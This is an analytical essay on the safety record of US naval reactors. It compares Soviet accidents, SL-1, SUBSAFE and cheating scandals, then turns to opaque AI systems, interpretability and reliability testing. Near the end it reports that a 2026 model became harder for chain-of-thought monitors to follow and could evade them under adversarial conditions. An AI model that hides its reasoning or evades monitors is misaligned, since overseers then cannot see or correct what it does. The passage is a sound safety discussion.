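Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender replied to him in *Culture and High Reliability Organizations* (1995), using the nuclear submarine as their case. They argued that a shared culture can reconcile central control with the need for people to act on their own. Written procedures and the chain of command keep control at the centre, while years of common selection, training and drill give everyone the same understanding of the plant and the same habits. A junior sailor can then act alone, because he will probably do what headquarters would have told him to. They built on the work of the organizational psychologist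 Karl Weick, who argued in 1987 that people who share assumptions can make separate decisions that still fit together.

On this view, Nuclear Power School teaches physics and also makes the judgments of thousands of people alike by teaching them the same reasons. Its value would then lie partly in its uniformity, and a brilliant operator who had learned a different theory of the plant could be a hazard.

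Field research on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers lends this some support. Roberts, Stout and Halpern (1994), in *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations*, found that the crews often changed how they made decisions, and that men at even the lowest levels could make important ones. The pattern depended on how complex and interdependent the task was, whether a rare event could bring catastrophe, and how accountable people felt. So the balance between central control and local discretion shifted with the situation. But the study had no unreliable ship for comparison, so it cannot show that these shifts made the carriers reliable.

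The closeness that lets a crew coordinate without orders can also help it hide mistakes. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied near-accidents with US nuclear weapons and argued that strong military discipline can breed excessive loyalty and lead units to cover up mistakes to protect their reputation.

### Hampton, Memphis and Charleston

In October 2007 the Navy disclosed that sailors on the attack submarine USS *Hampton* had skipped the required daily analysis of the reactor's water for more than a month and falsified the records to hide it, Fox News reported in *Safety Checks on Nuclear Submarine Went Undone for 1 Month, Navy Says*. The captain's superiors had found the problem in a routine review. They relieved him of command, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Commander of nuclear sub is relieved of duty after lapses* (2007), though the Navy said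 the submarine had never operated unsafely.

The Navy's full report, released the next year, traced falsified weekly chemistry tests back to November 2006, most of a year before the discovery, and found that crew members had also cheated on examinations for officers' advancement. According to Fox News' *11 Aboard Navy Sub Disciplined for Fraud, Cheating*, the Navy disciplined eleven officers and sailors and dismissed the chief engineer as well as the captain. The Navy found no damage to the core after the submarine's seven-month deployment.

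In late 2010 the Navy removed the captain of another attack submarine, USS *Memphis*, after finding that sailors had cheated on training examinations. The Associated Press, which obtained the investigation, reported that some received the answers by email before a test and others asked officers openly for the answer key. About a tenth of the crew faced punishment or removal.

The Charleston case was larger. In February 2014 the Navy announced that senior enlisted instructors at its training unit there had cheated on the written test for engineering watch supervisor, the senior enlisted post on a reactor watch. The cheating was discovered when a sailor who had been offered the answers reported it. By August the Navy had implicated 78 sailors, and Admiral Richardson, then the director, told the Associated Press that the cheating had gone on for at least seven years. The Navy planned to discharge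 at least 34 sailors, and ten more were under criminal investigation. About fifteen 24-week courses can pass through a training ship in seven years, so some students learned to run a reactor from instructors who had cheated on their own test.

In a later case, the company that owns Newport News Shipbuilding told the Navy in 2024 that some of its welders had knowingly skipped required steps. The Navy told Congress that the welds were on 26 ships, three of them already in service, including the submarine named after Rickover. It said the ships in service were safe to operate. No public report links the welds to a reactor plant.

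Taken at face value, these cases show serious weaknesses in the checking. *Hampton*'s false records survived for most of a year, and the Charleston ring for at least seven years. The Charleston instructors also had a shared culture, which they passed on to their successors. Written records and tests are the easiest parts of the system to fake, since a forged log can look as tidy as a genuine one. The examiners whom Duncan watched did not operate the equipment, so a board like theirs would have had to judge *Hampton*'s past water chemistry largely from the crew's own records.

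Defenders of the programme can answer that the Navy found the offenders, announced what they had done and ended careers. The three operator cases involved roughly 100 of the 158,000 people the programme has trained, or fewer than one in 1,500. That count includes only people who were caught, and a ring that lasted seven years suggests that others escaped detection. Someone who cheats on one test also misses only part of the training. The instructors were experienced sailors who had already trained at the school and on a prototype.

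But training alone, as either the critics or the defenders describe it, cannot explain why no reactor was damaged as a result. On *Hampton*, the plant probably protected the crew. Poor water chemistry damages metal over months or years, and an inherently stable reactor does not depend on perfect operation from minute to minute. The crew had lost an early warning, but others had time to notice the problem.

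Three Mile Island is a harder test of what training can do, because all four operators on shift were veterans of the Navy's nuclear programme. They saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps a cushion of steam above the water to steady the pressure. They had been trained never to let that tank fill completely, since without the cushion a small disturbance could overload the pipes. So they cut back the emergency cooling water while the core was running dry through the stuck valve. A full pressurizer may well be the greater danger in a small naval plant, which has far less decay heat, but the rule was wrong for this reactor.

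The comparison is imperfect because these men had left the Navy, retrained for a civilian licence, and worked for a company that had no equivalent of Naval Reactors. It still suggests that the training works best with the plants it was designed for. The public cases cannot show how many accidents the training has prevented, because the Navy does not publish its reports of real faults that crews handled well. They do show that crews and instructors have broken the rules for months or years at a time without causing a reactor accident.

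## Does the safety record depend on the conservatism?

The cheating on *Hampton* and at Charleston did no known damage to any reactor. One common explanation is that the plants themselves are forgiving, because Naval Reactors refuses to send unproven technology to sea. The argument has three premises:

1. Naval Reactors has an exceptional safety record.
2. Unproven technology causes reactor accidents.
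3. Naval Reactors kept unproven technology off its ships.

The argument concludes that the refusal explains the record. Premise 3 is nearly true. *Nautilus* had a new kind of fuel and *Seawolf* a sodium-cooled plant, but the Navy has sent no reactor as unfamiliar to sea since. Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not follow, because Naval Reactors also trained its people hard and kept its own engineers in charge, which may explain the record too. Other armed forces have run small reactors without doing all of these things, and their accidents help to separate the causes.

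### Counting Soviet reactor accidents

The Soviet Navy built more nuclear vessels than all other navies together. *Accidents in Nuclear Ships* (1996), an early inventory by the Danish reactor physicist Ølgaard, examines 61 reported events and discards 20 as too vague, not credible or duplicates. Of the remaining 41, 35 were Soviet or Russian, five were American and one was French. Sixteen of the 41 were reactor accidents, all on Soviet vessels, including the civilian icebreaker *Lenin*.

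Ølgaard estimated that up to 1994, Soviet and Russian ships had run for 7,700 reactor-years, American ships for 3,600, and British and French ships for 500 combined. The Soviet rate was about one accident per 480 reactor-years. His American figure is probably too low, since the Navy's total of 5,400 in 2003 implies more than 4,000 by 1994, but a higher figure would only strengthen the American record.

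Other counts differ because they define accidents differently:

- Kochetkov, Barabanova and Barchukov, in *Health Effects of Onboard Radiation Accidents in the Soviet Nuclear Submarines*, count eight severe accidents. Five were cooling failures and three were uncontrolled chain reactions.
- Alimov (2003), in *Bellona Demands Declassification of Accidents Aboard Soviet Submarines*, gives at least 15 submarines with reactor accidents. He wrote for Bellona, an environmental group that was pressing Russia to release its records.
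- *Operational and accident survey of Russian nuclear submarines for risk assessments* (2008) covers 9,335 reactor-years from 1959 to 2007. It classes 17 of 165 safety-related events as accidents.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Inventory of Radioactive Material Resulting from Historical Dumping, Accidents and Losses* (2015) is much less help here because it covers radioactive material that entered the sea or might have done so, and a core can melt inside a hull without releasing much. Its list of accidents at sea includes the 1985 explosion on the submarine K-431, but not the accidents on K-19 in 1961 or K-27 in 1968.

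Its separate list of dumped reactors is good physical evidence, though. The Soviet Navy dumped wrecked reactor plants in the Kara Sea, five of which still contained some or all of their fuel. Ølgaard matched each of the five to a known accident. He also matched five submarines with damaged cores, which were still awaiting disposal in the 1990s, to other accidents. So at least ten Soviet cores were damaged badly enough to leave remains that outsiders could count.

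Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two navies. If Soviet and American reactors had been equally safe, each accident would have had a 55 percent chance of being Soviet, based on 9,335 Soviet and Russian reactor-years and 7,600 for the US Navy. The chance that all eight severe accidents would be Soviet is then 0.55⁸, or less than 1 percent. For Ølgaard's 16 accidents, the chance is about one in 14,000.

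Secrecy could distort the comparison. Ølgaard warned that the US Navy might have been better at keeping its accidents out of the news. But small accidents would be easier to hide than melted cores, because a melted core leaves a ruined plant that has to be disposed of.

Ølgaard's figures also suggest that the American and other Western navies did something better with reactors in particular. Apart from reactor accidents, he counted 19 Soviet events, such as fires, floodings and propulsion failures, and six Western ones. Both sides had similar numbers of ship-years, because most Soviet submarines had two reactors. If Western reactors had been safer only by the same ratio as Western ships in general, about three to one, the West would have had around five reactor accidents, but it had none. The contrast is stronger if Western navies hid some of their fires and leaks.

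### K-19, K-27 and K-431

K-19 was the first Soviet nuclear submarine to carry ballistic missiles. On 4 July 1961, while she was on exercise in the North Atlantic, a pipe in the pressurizer system of one of her two water-cooled reactors cracked and the coolant began to boil. The reactor shut itself down, but decay heat heated the fuel to about 800 degrees Celsius. According to some of Ølgaard's sources, the designers had left out an emergency cooling system because it would have delayed the boat. According to another, she had one but it failed.

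The crew built a replacement from the ship's drinking-water supply and pipes taken from other systems. Teams of three welded it in the reactor compartment for five to ten minutes at a time, protected only by gas masks and raincoats. The replacement worked, but seven of them died of radiation sickness within ten days, and an officer died three months later. The crack probably came from an earlier pressure test in which the gauges failed and the pressure reached about 400 atmospheres, twice the design value. The captain, who was in charge of the test, did not report it, so nobody made repairs.

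K-27 is the best case for blaming new technology. Its two reactors used a molten mixture of lead and bismuth as coolant. Steam leaked into the metal from the steam generators and oxidized it, forming particles that could block the narrow channels through the core, so the designer required regular cleaning. The cleaning was due in May 1968, but the Soviet Navy ordered the submarine to sea for an exercise over the protests of its senior officers. On 24 May, the power of one reactor suddenly fell to 7 percent of its maximum. Particles had blocked the flow, and at least a fifth of the fuel elements were damaged. Five men died according to the first Russian account, and nine according to a later one.

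The coolant created that hazard, which a water-cooled plant would not have had. But the Navy had been told how to control the hazard and chose not to. Nobody who understood the plant had the authority to keep the submarine in port.

K-431 had an ordinary pressurized-water plant of a type that had been at sea for more than 20 years. On 10 August 1985, workers at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, finished refuelling one of its reactors and found that they had not seated the lid properly. They lifted it again with the control rods still attached, which the rules forbade. Reistad and Ølgaard (2006), in *Inventory and Source Term Evaluation of Russian Nuclear Power Plants*, add that the beam meant to limit the lift was out of position. The rods came out of the core with the lid, and the resulting chain reaction caused a steam explosion that killed ten people and threw a fuel element 70 to 80 metres.

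Almost the same accident had happened to K-11 in February 1965, at a shipyard on the White Sea. Workers there also lifted a badly placed lid with the rods attached, and the beam was too high to stop the rods. So in two decades the Soviet Navy had neither changed the equipment nor made sure that every yard followed the procedure. In Naval Reactors' system, the letter recording how engineers resolved the first case should have reached the people planning the later job.

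### How much of the Soviet record new technology explains

Fourteen of Ølgaard's 16 reactor accidents have a known general cause. The table groups them.

| What went wrong | Accidents | Coolant |
|---|---|---|
| The coolant solidified | 3 | Lead-bismuth |
| Impurities blocked the coolant | 1 | Lead-bismuth |
| A major leak drained the reactor | 3 | Water |
| Someone stopped the pumps or drained the core by mistake | 2 | Water |
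| Control rods came out during work on a shut-down reactor | 5 | Water |

Lead-bismuth plants had four of the 14 accidents, although the Soviet Navy built very few of them. Russian designers usually estimate their total experience with these reactors at about 80 reactor-years, which gives one accident per 20 reactor-years. The rate for the other 12 accidents, including the two of unknown cause, is about one per 630. Even if the true lead-bismuth total is twice the usual estimate, plants with this unfamiliar coolant had accidents at more than ten times the rate of water-cooled plants. So Premise 2 is correct that new technology can cause accidents.

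Even without its lead-bismuth reactors, the Soviet Navy would have had 12 reactor accidents, or one per 630 reactor-years. At that rate, the US Navy would have had about 12 in its 7,600 reactor-years. It had none, and refusing exotic coolants can't account for that difference.

A defender of conservatism can answer that the rule covers much more than coolants. The first Soviet water-cooled plants were also new, and a navy that insisted on wide margins would not have sent K-19 to sea without dependable emergency cooling. This explains the leaks well, since the four water-cooled submarines whose cooling failed all belonged to the early generations. It explains the five chain-reaction accidents in shipyards less well. Ølgaard found that all five happened with the reactor shut down and without working instruments. On K-140, in 1968, someone had wired the control rods wrongly, and a test drove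 them out of the core. On K-222, in 1980, shipyard workers supplied power to the rod drives while the crew was at lunch and the instruments were off.

A rule against novelty would not have prevented these mistakes, because they came from unsupervised work on plants that somebody understood. A more forgiving design might have prevented some of them.

### American platforms and Soviet leaps

The management scholars Bierly, Gallagher and Spender (2008), in *Innovation and Learning in High-Reliability Organizations*, compared how the US and Soviet navies developed attack submarines from 1970 to 2000. They describe the American method as a "platform strategy", which means keeping one basic design in service for a long time and changing parts of it separately. The Los Angeles class, for example, gained vertical missile tubes but kept the same basic design. Soviet design bureaus instead tried out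 new ideas by building several types at once, some for hunting submarines and others for attacking American carriers.

They argue that the platform helps a navy learn, because a lesson from one boat applies to the others when most of the fleet is alike. A change to one part is also less likely to disrupt the rest. They also admit that a platform makes radical innovation harder and gives a navy fewer operational options. The Alfa class, with its lead-bismuth reactor, was faster and could dive deeper than its American rivals, but the Soviet Navy retired all but one in 1990 and gave the remaining boat a conventional reactor.

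A later paper by Bierly, Gallagher and Spender, *Innovation decision making in high-risk organizations* (2014), traced how each navy reached its decisions. A short Oxford University Press article on the same comparison, *Innovation and safety in high-risk organizations*, lists four reasons for American reliability, only one of which directly concerns caution about new designs. People in the US system communicated more openly, power was more widely spread (which discouraged radical designs), decision makers had to deal with several groups, including shipyards and Congress, and Rickover strongly advocated safety.

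This research cannot isolate the effect of the platform because the two countries it compares differed in much besides their submarine policy, including the quality of their shipyards and the freedom to report bad news. Naval Reactors is also an awkward example of shared power, since its director could overrule everybody on the reactor. Power could still have been shared if outsiders limited what the Navy could build and Rickover controlled how it built the engine.

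### SL-1 and the Army's small reactors

The US Army is a closer comparison, since it ran its reactor programme in the same years and under the same Atomic Energy Commission. From the 1950s to the 1970s, it built eight small nuclear plants to power remote bases. SL-1, in Idaho, was the prototype for a plant to supply Arctic radar stations. It was water-cooled and produced 3 megawatts of heat.

On the night of 3 January 1961, three operators were reconnecting the control rods after a holiday shutdown. The job required one of them to raise the central rod about 4 inches by hand. It rose about 20 inches, for reasons nobody has established, and the reactor's power surged within a few thousandths of a second. The core boiled explosively, throwing the whole vessel about 9 feet into the air and killing all three men.

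Withdrawing SL-1's central rod alone could start the reactor, a weakness that a conservative designer should have rejected. American designers afterwards adopted the rule that a core must stay shut down even with its most powerful rod fully out. There had also been earlier warnings at SL-1. Control rods had repeatedly stuck, and the boron strips that absorbed neutrons and helped restrain the reaction had been flaking away.

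Supervision was also weak. The Commission owned the reactor, a contractor ran it and the armed forces supplied the crew, so no single office had technical responsibility for it. The contractor had no engineer on duty that night. Narrow margins and divided responsibility both contributed, but we can't tell from one accident which mattered more. SL-1 closely resembles the Soviet shipyard accidents, because in each case someone moved control rods out of a reactor that everyone assumed was safely shut down.

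SL-1 also complicates the case for prototypes. This prototype revealed a dangerous fault before anyone depended on the design, but the accident killed its crew. Full-scale testing protects people only if the test has safety margins and supervision.

The Army's eight plants ran for roughly 60 reactor-years, judging by the dates they opened and closed. If they had been as safe as the Navy's, the chance that a single accident would fall in the Army's 60 reactor-years rather than the Navy's 7,600 would be less than 1 percent. That calculation is somewhat biased in the Navy's favor, because the famous SL-1 accident is the reason people compare the two programs.

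A Navy construction unit ran one of the eight, a small pressurized-water reactor at McMurdo Station in Antarctica, from 1962 to 1972. Naval Reactors neither designed nor controlled it. The plant had frequent faults, and the Navy closed it after finding wet insulation around the reactor vessel and fearing that the metal had cracked. The Navy then shipped thousands of tons of contaminated soil and rock out of Antarctica. Nobody reported a melted core, but the plant did far worse than the ones at sea, so Navy operation and a pressurized-water design were evidently not enough to match the fleet's safety record.

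### The Royal Navy

Under a 1958 agreement, the United States sold Britain a complete S5W reactor plant for its first nuclear submarine, HMS *Dreadnought*. Rolls-Royce developed later plants of the same general kind, with prototypes on land at Dounreay in Scotland, so the Royal Navy kept most of the American technological conservatism. But the Ministry of Defence, the Navy and Rolls-Royce divided the work, and Britain had no single office like Naval Reactors, whose director serves for eight years.

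No British submarine is known to have had a reactor accident. A clean record with the same technology under a different organization would suggest that the technology explains more of the US record, but Britain has had far too few reactors to establish this. Even over the 500 reactor-years that Ølgaard attributed to Britain and France together, a record without accidents would rule out only accident rates above about one per 170 reactor-years.

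Smaller problems suggest that the British margins were narrower. In May 2000 a pipe in the primary system of HMS *Tireless* cracked, and the submarine spent about a year under repair in Gibraltar. The Royal Navy inspected its other attack submarines and found similar flaws in some. In 2012 the prototype reactor at Dounreay showed slight radioactivity in its cooling water, which the government attributed to a microscopic breach in the fuel cladding. The government told Parliament two years later and decided to refuel HMS *Vanguard* as a precaution.

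The ministry's own nuclear regulator had already judged, in a 2009 paper partly released in 2011, that British submarine plants fell well short of good practice in coping with a loss of coolant and in controlling the boat's depth after a reactor shutdown. Britain has since drawn on American design for its next reactor. Either the American plants are better, or Britain publishes more about its problems. None of these events would count as a reactor accident under the US programme's wording, so any equivalent American events might never have become public.

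### SUBSAFE

SUBSAFE is the best evidence that an organization can be safe without avoiding new technology. The Navy created it in 1963 after the loss of *Thresher*. According to The National Interest's *How the Tragic Sinking of Two Nuclear Submarines Transformed the U.S. Navy*, institutions often need such a shock before they change. SUBSAFE covers the pressure hull, every system that could let the sea in, and the equipment for surfacing if the boat floods.

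Each part inside that boundary must have what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, a record of a measurement, test or inspection that another person can check. A valve that looks sound but has no such record does not qualify. The Navy certifies a submarine before sea trials, and any later work on a covered system needs new evidence.

SUBSAFE does not ban new technology. The Seawolf class of the 1990s, which shares only a name with the sodium-cooled boat, had a stronger hull steel than earlier submarines. In 1991 the shipyard found cracks in the first boat's welds, and redoing them delayed the boat by about a year. The Virginia class introduced computer-driven steering and diving controls and a camera mast that does not pass through the hull. The Navy wrote separate certification rules for the controls.

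The Navy often points out that it lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and has lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. Many of the 16 were primitive boats, so 1945 to 1963 is a fairer comparison. The Navy lost three submarines outside combat in those years: one after a battery explosion, one in a collision, and *Thresher*. Only *Thresher* was the kind of loss that SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. At that rate of one in 18 years, we would expect three or four more by now, so the clean record is encouraging but not overwhelming evidence that SUBSAFE works.

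SUBSAFE's weak point is that it relies on records that can be falsified. A metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness tests on steel castings for Navy submarines from 1985 until 2017, and pleaded guilty in 2021. The case covered more than 240 batches of steel. The Navy's auditors had relied on her records for three decades, much as *Hampton*'s superiors relied on the chemistry logs.

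A hull is also easier to certify than many other systems, because engineers can state in advance what a weld must withstand and then measure whether it does. Laboratories can test a new steel as they tested older ones, by pulling a sample apart. Verification could replace conservatism for hulls partly because everyone agreed on what to verify.

### Rival explanations

Four features of naval reactors, rather than any of the three properties, might explain the clean record. Each explanation looks strong when we compare the US Navy with American power stations, but weaker when we compare it with the Soviet Navy.

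Naval reactors have small cores and run mostly at low power. Ølgaard puts their power at about one-thirtieth of Chernobyl's, which leaves far less decay heat to remove. But Soviet submarines also had small pressurized-water cores and spent long periods in port, and at least seven of them had serious accidents. Size may therefore explain why the US Navy did better than Three Mile Island's owners, but not why it did better than the Soviet Navy.

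Standard designs let Naval Reactors apply the lessons of one S5W reactor to all the others, while American power companies ordered plants from several makers and modified them. But standardization helps only if someone collects the lessons. The Soviet Navy also built long runs of submarines with nearly the same reactor, including K-431.

**Generous funding** may also explain the record. Naval Reactors could ask for more money when no safe solution fitted the budget, an option no power company has. This explanation is the hardest to test because neither navy has published comparable accounts. Money may have paid for much of the training and inspection, in which case it helped make the three properties possible more than it offers a rival explanation. The Soviet accidents suggest that time was at least as scarce as money. Some of Ølgaard's sources blamed K-19's missing cooling system on the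 schedule, and K-27 sailed to keep to the schedule of an exercise.

Naval reactors are free of commercial pressure because they have no shareholders and lose no revenue when they stop, but this was also true of Soviet ones. The Soviet Navy still faced pressure from commanders and from competition with a stronger rival. American reactors were probably protected more by an office with the power to refuse such pressure than by the absence of pressure.

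### What conservatism adds

The cases so far can be sorted roughly by how familiar the plant was and how well someone took responsibility for it and trained for it. The labels in the table partly reflect hindsight, since nobody would call K-431's shipyard well supervised after its accident. But most of the failures involved a fault that was identifiable at the time, such as an unreported test, an overruled officer or a broken rule.

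| | Strong ownership and training | Weak ownership or training |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar plant** | US fleet since about 1960: no reactor accident | K-11, K-431: chain reactions during refuelling |
| **New plant** | *Nautilus*: no accident; *Seawolf*: leaks, no accident | K-19, K-27: damaged cores; SL-1: three deaths |

Familiar technology did not prevent accidents on the boats in the upper right cell. The lower left cell suggests that a strong owner can manage new technology, but it holds few ships and only a handful of reactor-years from when their plants were new. Even if new plants under Rickover had the same accident rate as the Soviet lead-bismuth reactors, one per 20 reactor-years, *Seawolf* would probably have completed its two years on sodium without an accident.

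Conservatism itself also contributes to safety. Wide margins and a self-stabilizing core limit the damage from mistakes whether or not the operators understand them, as they probably did on *Hampton*. This protection is always present and does not depend on anyone's honesty. The SL-1 core lacked such margins, and one wrong movement of a control rod killed its three operators.

A larger effect may come through the other two properties. Nuclear Power School can spend 24 weeks teaching students the reasons behind what they do because engineers have worked out those reasons, and because the plant a student learns will still be in service when that student is a chief petty officer. A headquarters engineer can spend years becoming the authority on one kind of valve only if the fleet keeps using it. Bierly and colleagues likewise argue that stable platforms let lessons accumulate. The operators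 at Three Mile Island were well trained, but part of their training was for a different plant.

If that is right, a programme that dropped conservatism would lose its margins, its experts would know less, and its courses would go out of date sooner, even if it kept every rule about ownership and training. Rickover's office managed without a familiar plant in the early 1950s, but it had very few ships to look after, and for a time *Nautilus* had much of the attention of two laboratories. Bringing out many new designs at once, as the Soviet Navy came close to doing, would have spread the same people over all of them.

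Conservatism contributed to the safety record more through margins and stability than through the refusal of exotic reactors. Judging by the Soviet evidence, that refusal prevented a few accidents at most. Margins prevented others, probably including some that nobody noticed. Stability also gave people lasting designs to train on and take ownership of, and the public record contains no case of a large fleet that had good training and ownership without it. SUBSAFE comes closest, but it certifies parts that engineers can measure individually.

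### Reactors on bases

The US armed forces are now in effect setting up another comparison. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Army to have a reactor operating at a base in the United States by 30 September 2028. Under its Janus programme, the Army intends to have companies build, own and run microreactors, which are small enough for most of the plant to be made in a factory. In November 2025 the Army named nine candidate sites. Crane, a military site in Indiana where the Navy develops and tests weapons and electronics, is also due to receive a microreactor under a plan announced in September 2026.

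Many of these designs use coolants or fuels with little operating history, and the schedule leaves only a few years between choosing a design and running it. The companies will hold much of the technical knowledge and the Army will regulate them, whereas Naval Reactors keeps technical knowledge and regulation together. This division recalls SL-1, although today's designers have had 65 years to learn from that accident. Several designs rely on fuel particles with tough ceramic coatings, which should contain radioactive material at temperatures that would melt a submarine's fuel. A defender of the programme can fairly call this a wide safety margin of a different kind.

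Naval Reactors has no automatic role in reactors that supply electricity to bases, even Navy bases, because Executive Order 12344 gives its director authority over propulsion plants. Its engineers could advise, and former Navy operators are likely to work at some of the sites, as they do at civilian plants, but neither would give the office the power to stop a reactor from starting.

Results will come slowly. Ten microreactors running for ten years would accumulate 100 reactor-years. If none had an accident, the rule of three would exclude only rates above about one accident per 33 reactor-years, which is higher than the rate for the whole Soviet nuclear fleet.

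## Whether an opaque AI system can be understood, tested and owned

Many of the new microreactors use coolants with little operating history, but physicists can calculate in advance how well each coolant will carry heat out of a core. Nobody can make an equivalent calculation for an opaque AI system. Naval Reactors' conservatism, ownership and training all depend on somebody being able to work out why a machine behaves as it does. Opacity makes part of that work impossible and the rest slower and more expensive.

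### What makes a system opaque

The developer of an AI system chooses a program's structure and collects many examples. A training process then adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the program, called weights, until its answers fit the examples, so nobody chooses the individual weights. An image classifier learns to sort pictures into categories such as "tank" and "truck". A language model learns to continue a piece of text, which lets it answer questions.

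A trained AI model is opaque because nobody can derive its behaviour from its design. Anyone with the weights can run the model on a question and see the answer, but there is no general way to predict how it will answer questions that nobody has tried. Reactor engineers can predict how their plants will behave in untried conditions. For example, they can calculate how far the power will fall as the water heats up, even at a temperature that no crew has seen.

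An opaque system also fails without any visible fault. When a pump fails, an inspector can find the worn bearing. Software does not wear out, as the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli pointed out in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A mistake in a program is there from the start and shows up when a particular input triggers it. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually trace a wrong answer to particular lines and correct them. A trained model has no such lines, because the same weights and arithmetic produce both its right and wrong answers.

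An opaque AI system's behaviour can also change with every update. Further training shifts many weights at once, so a correction on one subject can alter the answers on another. Developers have to test the whole model again after retraining because they can't list what the change affects, as an engineer can list the systems connected to a replaced valve.

Opacity is different from secrecy. The Navy's reactor core designs are secret, but the engineers at Naval Reactors understand them. Some AI models remain opaque even though the companies that made them publish the weights for anyone to download. The Navy has known about the problem for years. *AI Safety* (Lewis, 2019), an action plan for the Navy from the research organization CNA, listed "unpredictability and unexplainability" among the general risks of AI, along with bias and tampering.

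### What operators could learn

Students at Nuclear Power School learn why a reactor's power falls when the water heats up. Instructors could teach a good deal about an AI system too. The operator of an image classifier could learn what kinds of pictures it trained on, how often it makes mistakes in fog or at long range, and that it may have learned to recognize the background instead of the vehicle. The user of a language model could learn that it produces fluent text whether or not the content is true, and that slightly rewording a question can change the answer.

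*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), a critique of military AI from the AI Now Institute, reports that general-purpose models are less accurate in languages other than English, especially Arabic. An intelligence analyst who knows this can ask a human linguist to check a translation before anyone relies on it.

But nearly all of this knowledge is about how often a system fails, not why. If a classifier is wrong 2 percent of the time in clear weather, its operator still doesn't know which answers are wrong. The throttleman on a submarine knows what closing the throttles is for, so he can recognize when flooding has made the usual step dangerous. An operator who knows only error rates can't tell that the present case is an exception, unless it resembles one that somebody has already measured.

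Opacity therefore removes the part of Rickover's training that taught operators the reasons for what they do. A school can still select people carefully, examine them often and drill them in checking a system's answers, and crews can still report every mistake they find. Headquarters could collect those reports, as it does for valves, but it could not look up the cause and rewrite the procedure. It could instead warn other crews or ask for a retrained model, which might make different mistakes.

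### What researchers can see inside a model

AI systems may not always be opaque. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which computations inside a trained model produce its behaviour. If they succeeded completely, instructors could again teach the reasons for a system's behaviour.

Researchers are a long way from understanding how opaque AI systems work. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability research, describes the field's methods as largely limited to small or simplified models, with little use outside research. The field has no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is faithful to what the model computes, and researchers can give several explanations for the same part of a network. According to the survey, the meaning of a model's internal signals can also shift between stages of training, so an explanation that was right before an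 update might be wrong after it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews the same field with safety in mind. Researchers who find a mechanism often cannot tell whether it is the whole cause of a behaviour or one of several that work together. Finding a mechanism also does not guarantee control over it, partly because of the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate for a part that researchers have switched off. A change that works on one model may not work on another.

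That last problem would matter a great deal to an office like Naval Reactors, which learned by applying lessons from one S5W reactor to the other 96 submarines with the same plant. The 2026 review calls these difficulties "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". That may be right, but an engineer who must approve a system this year cannot use an explanation that researchers may find ten years from now.

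Developers can also use a simpler method, which is to monitor a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many language models write before they answer. Automatic monitors read this text for signs of trouble. This does not explain why the model wrote those steps, but it can show that the model is about to do something it should not. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper whose co-authors included OpenAI researchers called the method valuable but "fragile".

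Chain-of-thought monitoring has since become less effective for at least one leading model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its safety documents for the model reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could follow the chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that Astra scored significantly lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths. OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions.

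OpenAI had reasons not to publish this finding, which makes it more credible. It also reported that the evidence came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. These findings are compatible, because a model that breaks fewer restrictions can still be harder to monitor.

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "looped" processing, in which a model passes its data through the same layers several times and can do more of its work without writing anything down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They expected other companies to copy the technique and extend it until no human could follow a model's reasoning at all. Reactor designers have generally given operators more instruments over time, whereas AI developers can improve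 performance by giving up some of a model's written reasoning, one of the few means they have of monitoring it.

### How many trials a test needs

Engineers can also test a system without understanding how it works, by feeding it realistic inputs and counting its mistakes. This is the obvious substitute when they can't understand the system.

Suppose the Navy wants to show, by testing alone, that a system gives a dangerously wrong answer less than once in 10,000 uses. Engineers grade protective equipment by how often it fails when needed, using a standard scale of "safety integrity levels" that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce. One failure in 10,000 is the border between the scale's two strictest levels. By the rule of three, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure for 95 percent confidence. For 99 percent confidence, they need about 46,000.

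A system that only just met the requirement would have a 5 percent chance of passing this test. To have a 90 percent chance, a system would need a true failure rate of about one in 285,000. A system that fails the test may therefore still be adequate.

British engineers did something similar for Sizewell B, a pressurized-water nuclear power station in England, where a computer system shuts the reactor down when sensor readings leave the safe range. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, report that the system was tested on 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail in fewer than one in 1,000. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, apparently discussing the same system, calculate that 4,603 correct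 responses are enough for 99 percent confidence in that claim.

The statistics hold only under certain conditions, according to a presentation on testing such equipment by EDF Energy (2024), which runs Britain's nuclear power stations. Testers must draw the trials at random from a realistic model of how people will use the device. One trial must not influence the next, and someone must be able to recognize every failure. The Sizewell B tests met these conditions unusually well. Each simulated emergency should have ended in a shutdown, so failures were easy to spot, and the system reset itself after every shutdown.

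A system that answers questions about faulty pumps is harder to check. If an experienced technician took 20 minutes to check each answer, checking 30,000 would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work. A navy could manage that. Checking 30,000 nominated targets would be much harder, because in many attacks nobody learns for certain who was in the building.

### Testing for war, and testing again

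The need for realistic trials is the greatest obstacle in military use. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example in which real use differs from the test. A system passes 3,000 trials spread over five kinds of emergency, which supports a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence. Only six of those trials were of the rarest kind. If that kind then rises from 0.2 percent of real emergencies to 10.2 percent, the same trials support a failure rate of at most about 40 in 1,000.

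The remedy takes few extra trials when engineers know which kinds of emergency to expect. In the example, 300 extra trials of the rare kind reduce the damage from a factor of 40 to a little over two, and 300 extra trials of every kind remove it.

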